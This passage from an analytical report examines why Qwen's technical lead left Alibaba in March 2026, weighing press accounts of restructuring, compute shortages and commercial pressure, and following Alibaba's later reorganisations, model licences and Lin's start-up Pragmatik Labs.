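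He also disagreed with the idea on technical grounds. For a year he had argued that the people responsible for pre-training, post-training and infrastructure (the computing systems used for training) should work more closely together. Qwen3.5 gives some idea why, because engineers on the training system and researchers on the model would have had to work out together how to reuse the router's choices in reinforcement learning.

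Alibaba had reasons for the change too. Lin's team had expanded into images, speech and robotics, which other groups in the lab were already working on. The team had once proposed merging with the Wan team, and when that failed it built its own image model. In mid-2025 it began building its own infrastructure group, although Alibaba Cloud already had one that served the whole lab. Tongyi Lab now planned to organise work by training stage, much as ByteDance did for its main Doubao models.

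LatePost wrote only that the resignation was "likely" related to the restructuring. Jiang Fang, Alibaba's chief people officer, acknowledged the restructuring at the staff meeting and admitted that the company had explained it badly. Caixin reported that Lin had disagreed with separating pre-training from post-training and had wanted his team's infrastructure to be more independent. 36Kr confirmed that Lin submitted the resignation himself, despite rumours that Alibaba had forced him out, but the prospect of a smaller role may still have made him feel pushed.

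The restructuring was already under way when the small models came out, so they cannot have prompted it. LatePost found the timing odd because companies usually reorganise research teams after a clear setback, but Qwen's reputation and morale were both fairly strong.

### The researcher from Google's Gemini team

Zhou Hao had worked on Gemini 3.0 at Google DeepMind. He joined Alibaba in January 2026, worked briefly at Quark, and then moved to Tongyi Lab, where he reported directly to Zhou Jingren.

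Willison wrote on 4 March that a trigger for the resignation seemed to be a reorganisation that put a new hire from the Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but said he had not confirmed this. 36Kr treated the claim that Zhou Hao would replace Lin as a rumour and reported that the company was still discussing Zhou's role. LatePost reported that Zhou was taking over post-training from Yu, and later events support its account. In November 2026 he was still Qwen's post-training chief, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026), and Alibaba had by then given Lin's old position to someone else.

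Zhou Hao's arrival may still have mattered to Lin, because a head of post-training who reported to Lin's boss would have taken a central part of the work away from Lin, much as the planned split would have. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) says that Lin "reportedly did not accept the new arrangement easily", without identifying who reported it. The launches have little to do with this explanation, since Alibaba hired Zhou before it released any Qwen3.5 model. Zhou had spent a few weeks at Quark, which belonged to the same consumer group as the Qwen app, but that does not show that the app's managers had any part in his move.

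### Computing power and hiring

At the meeting, staff asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own researchers were short of it and could not hire freely. Zhou Jingren replied that resources were tight and that the difference had historical causes. He said the company was working on a broader plan but gave no details. According to Recode China AI, he also suggested that he himself had been marginalised within the company.

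Lin's superior agreed that the shortage was real. Cheng puts the core Qwen team at slightly more than 100 people, while ByteDance's model division reportedly had nearly 2,000. Recode China AI lists "resource battles" among the forces that seemed to push Lin out, but adds that no single reason has been confirmed. It also notes that leading only one part of a divided team would have reduced his access to GPUs. LatePost and 36Kr did not report that he resigned over resources, and 36Kr described the limits as long-standing.

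Recode China AI also connected the shortage with the app, arguing that a larger app would need more computers to answer its users and leave fewer for research. This is a commentator's inference, but it is plausible given how overloaded the app was in early February. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), from April, describes a different problem in its machine-written digest, which attributes a utilisation rate of only 50% over the Lunar New Year to divided control of resources. The digest does not specify which resources, but if they were computers, Alibaba had idle machines during the holiday and the problem was how it allocated them.

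### Open research and commercial goals

LatePost reported that Alibaba's leaders valued open models mainly as a way to sell cloud services and build a "super AI app". It also reported that some executives were not fully satisfied with the Qwen3.5 flagship and called it a "half-finished product".

That is the most direct reported link between a launch and the trouble inside Alibaba. The criticism had some basis, since Qwen3.5 trailed the best closed models and some Chinese start-ups' models in programming. But the executives are anonymous, and LatePost did not report that their opinion led to the reorganisation, or that Lin resigned because of it.

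LatePost also wrote that the holiday campaign had not significantly narrowed the app's gap with Doubao. By QuestMobile's figures, Doubao's lead fell modestly, from about 69 million daily users in January to 58 million in February, but the relative change was large, with Qwen growing from a thirteenth of Doubao's size to two fifths. An executive could have called the campaign a success or a disappointment based on these figures. Either verdict would have reflected more on Wu Jia's unit than on Lin's, and previous-generation models handled most of the holiday orders.

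Recode China AI argued that Alibaba now expected Qwen to support its cloud and consumer businesses as well as attract downloads, and that such pressure could destabilise a research team. Some employees told 36Kr that the company's changing AI strategy had diverged from the model team's priorities, which Alibaba has not confirmed. Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, thought friction between open source and business would be normal, but called this "pure speculation". Caixin reported that the disputes over the lab's structure reflected Alibaba Cloud's shift towards products for particular industries.

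Commercial pressure may therefore help explain why Alibaba wanted to reorganise the team. There is much less evidence that Lin left to defend open source. Zhou Jingren had set the open-source policy, and Alibaba had just released eight open models in two weeks.

### Alibaba's response

Executives told the staff meeting that they were expanding Qwen, not cutting it back, and that internal politics had nothing to do with the changes. They called the models the whole group's top priority. Recode China AI reports that when someone asked whether Lin could return, the personnel chief said the company put no one on a pedestal and would not make exceptions at any cost.

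Eddie Wu confirmed Lin's departure in a letter to staff on 5 March and said Zhou Jingren would keep running Tongyi Lab. Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) describes a new task force, led by Eddie Wu, Zhou and the group's chief technology officer, Wu Zeming, that would bring resources from across the group to model development. Eddie Wu also promised to keep the open-source strategy, spend more on research and hire more people, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). These measures dealt with the complaints about resources, but Alibaba does not seem to have dropped the plan to divide the team.

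Investors reacted mildly to Lin's resignation. Alibaba's shares were down 4% on the afternoon of 4 March, but the Iran war had also pulled the Hong Kong market down 2.8% that day, according to Reuters' *Alibaba's Qwen AI division head becomes latest exec to leave this year*.

### The reorganisations and Dayiheng Liu

On 16 March Alibaba formed Alibaba Token Hub, with Eddie Wu in direct charge. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* lists five units in it:

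- Tongyi Laboratory, which builds the models
- the MaaS ("model as a service") business, which provides technical infrastructure for AI
- the Qwen Business Unit, which runs the app
- Wukong, which is building a work platform for companies
- an AI Innovation unit, which looks for new applications

The researchers and the app's staff remained in separate units but now had the same boss. The new group shows that Alibaba wanted its models and products closer together. Alibaba announced the group 13 days after Lin resigned, so it is weak evidence of what he objected to.

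In April Alibaba turned Tongyi Lab into a business unit, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). On 8 June it merged that unit with another lab to form Token Foundry, again directly under Eddie Wu. Zhou Jingren became the group's chief scientist and took charge of a new research institute, according to 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026). Zhou, who had been Lin's boss, stopped running the Qwen models within about three months of Lin's resignation.

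Lin had no permanent successor until September, when Alibaba made Dayiheng Liu head of the Qwen language models. In *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*, Osawa cites two employees who said the appointment made the team's leadership clearer after the repeated reorganisations. Liu had joined Alibaba in 2021, and at the emergency meeting in March he put the Qwen team's questions to the executives.

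Liu's record suggests that Qwen depended on Lin less than outsiders assumed. 凤凰网's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), a commentary on Liu's first public appearance in the job, credits him with leading the development of the language models from the first Qwen to Qwen3.5. The piece is admiring and may overstate his role, but someone with long experience of pre-training clearly stayed. The commentary also says Liu was in charge of pre-training, post-training and coding after Lin left. If so, one person for a time oversaw the stages that the lab had planned to separate. It is unclear how much of the original plan Alibaba carried out.

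### Later releases and their licences

An investor told 36Kr in March that Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year if the departing group really left. Alibaba's release dates show no such delay:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 30 March | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | Closed |
| Qwen3.6 | April | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus | May and June | Closed |
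| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August, weights on 12 August | Open, with a revenue condition |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 26 August | Open, under Alibaba's own licence |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Hosted, licence for any weights unclear |

The team must have done much of the work on the spring releases before Lin left, so the summer models are a better test of how it managed without him. By June, Qwen3.7 ranked among the top three in the world for coding, one of Qwen3.5's weaker areas, according to 凤凰网's report on Token Foundry. In September, Qwen3.8-Max ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index of agent tasks but only seventh on its Intelligence Index.

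These results still depended partly on work from Lin's time. Qwen3.8 kept the combination of Gated DeltaNet and full attention that the team had adopted while he was in charge, and many of the people who built it had worked under him. The later models show that the team could continue without Lin, but not whether it would have done better with him.

Recode China AI predicted in March that Alibaba would invest less in open models. The evidence since then is mixed. Alibaba kept all of Qwen3.7 closed, but it had done the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025, while Lin was technical lead. After Qwen3.7, it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, six times as many as the Qwen3.5 flagship. A company that earns more than $50 million in 12 months from providing models needs a commercial licence to use the model. The open version also lacks the hosted version's image input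 and cannot answer without reasoning first.

Those terms are stricter than the Apache 2.0 licence of the Qwen3.5 flagship. They are consistent with the worry about lost API sales that LatePost reported in March, since they apply to the firms most able to compete with Alibaba Cloud. Small developers lost little, because Qwen3.8-27B came out two days later under Apache 2.0. Liu said in September that Qwen would stay open and that a 27B version of Qwen4 would have priority among the open releases.

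### Lin's start-up

Lin announced his own company, Pragmatik Labs, on 12 August. The Shanghai company is developing agents for "both the digital and physical worlds", according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026). Its main operating company dates from 13 May, about ten weeks after he resigned. At Alibaba, his robotics work had overlapped with another team's. He can now pursue both kinds of agent at one company, though he has not given that as his reason for leaving.

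The first funding round for Lin's AI company raised about $220 million and valued it at about $2 billion. The venture capital firms Gaorong and HSG put in $100 million each, and Tencent, Alibaba's rival, put in $20 million. Lin kept 88% of the shares, 20% directly and the rest through two entities he controls, according to 每日经济新闻's *前阿里千问技术负责人林俊旸创办AI公司，估值20亿美元，腾讯跟投* (2026).

By November the valuation had reached $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026). The round that set this valuation raised only tens of millions of dollars. Investors were betting on what Lin would build next, so the valuation is a poor measure of how much of Qwen's success was his.
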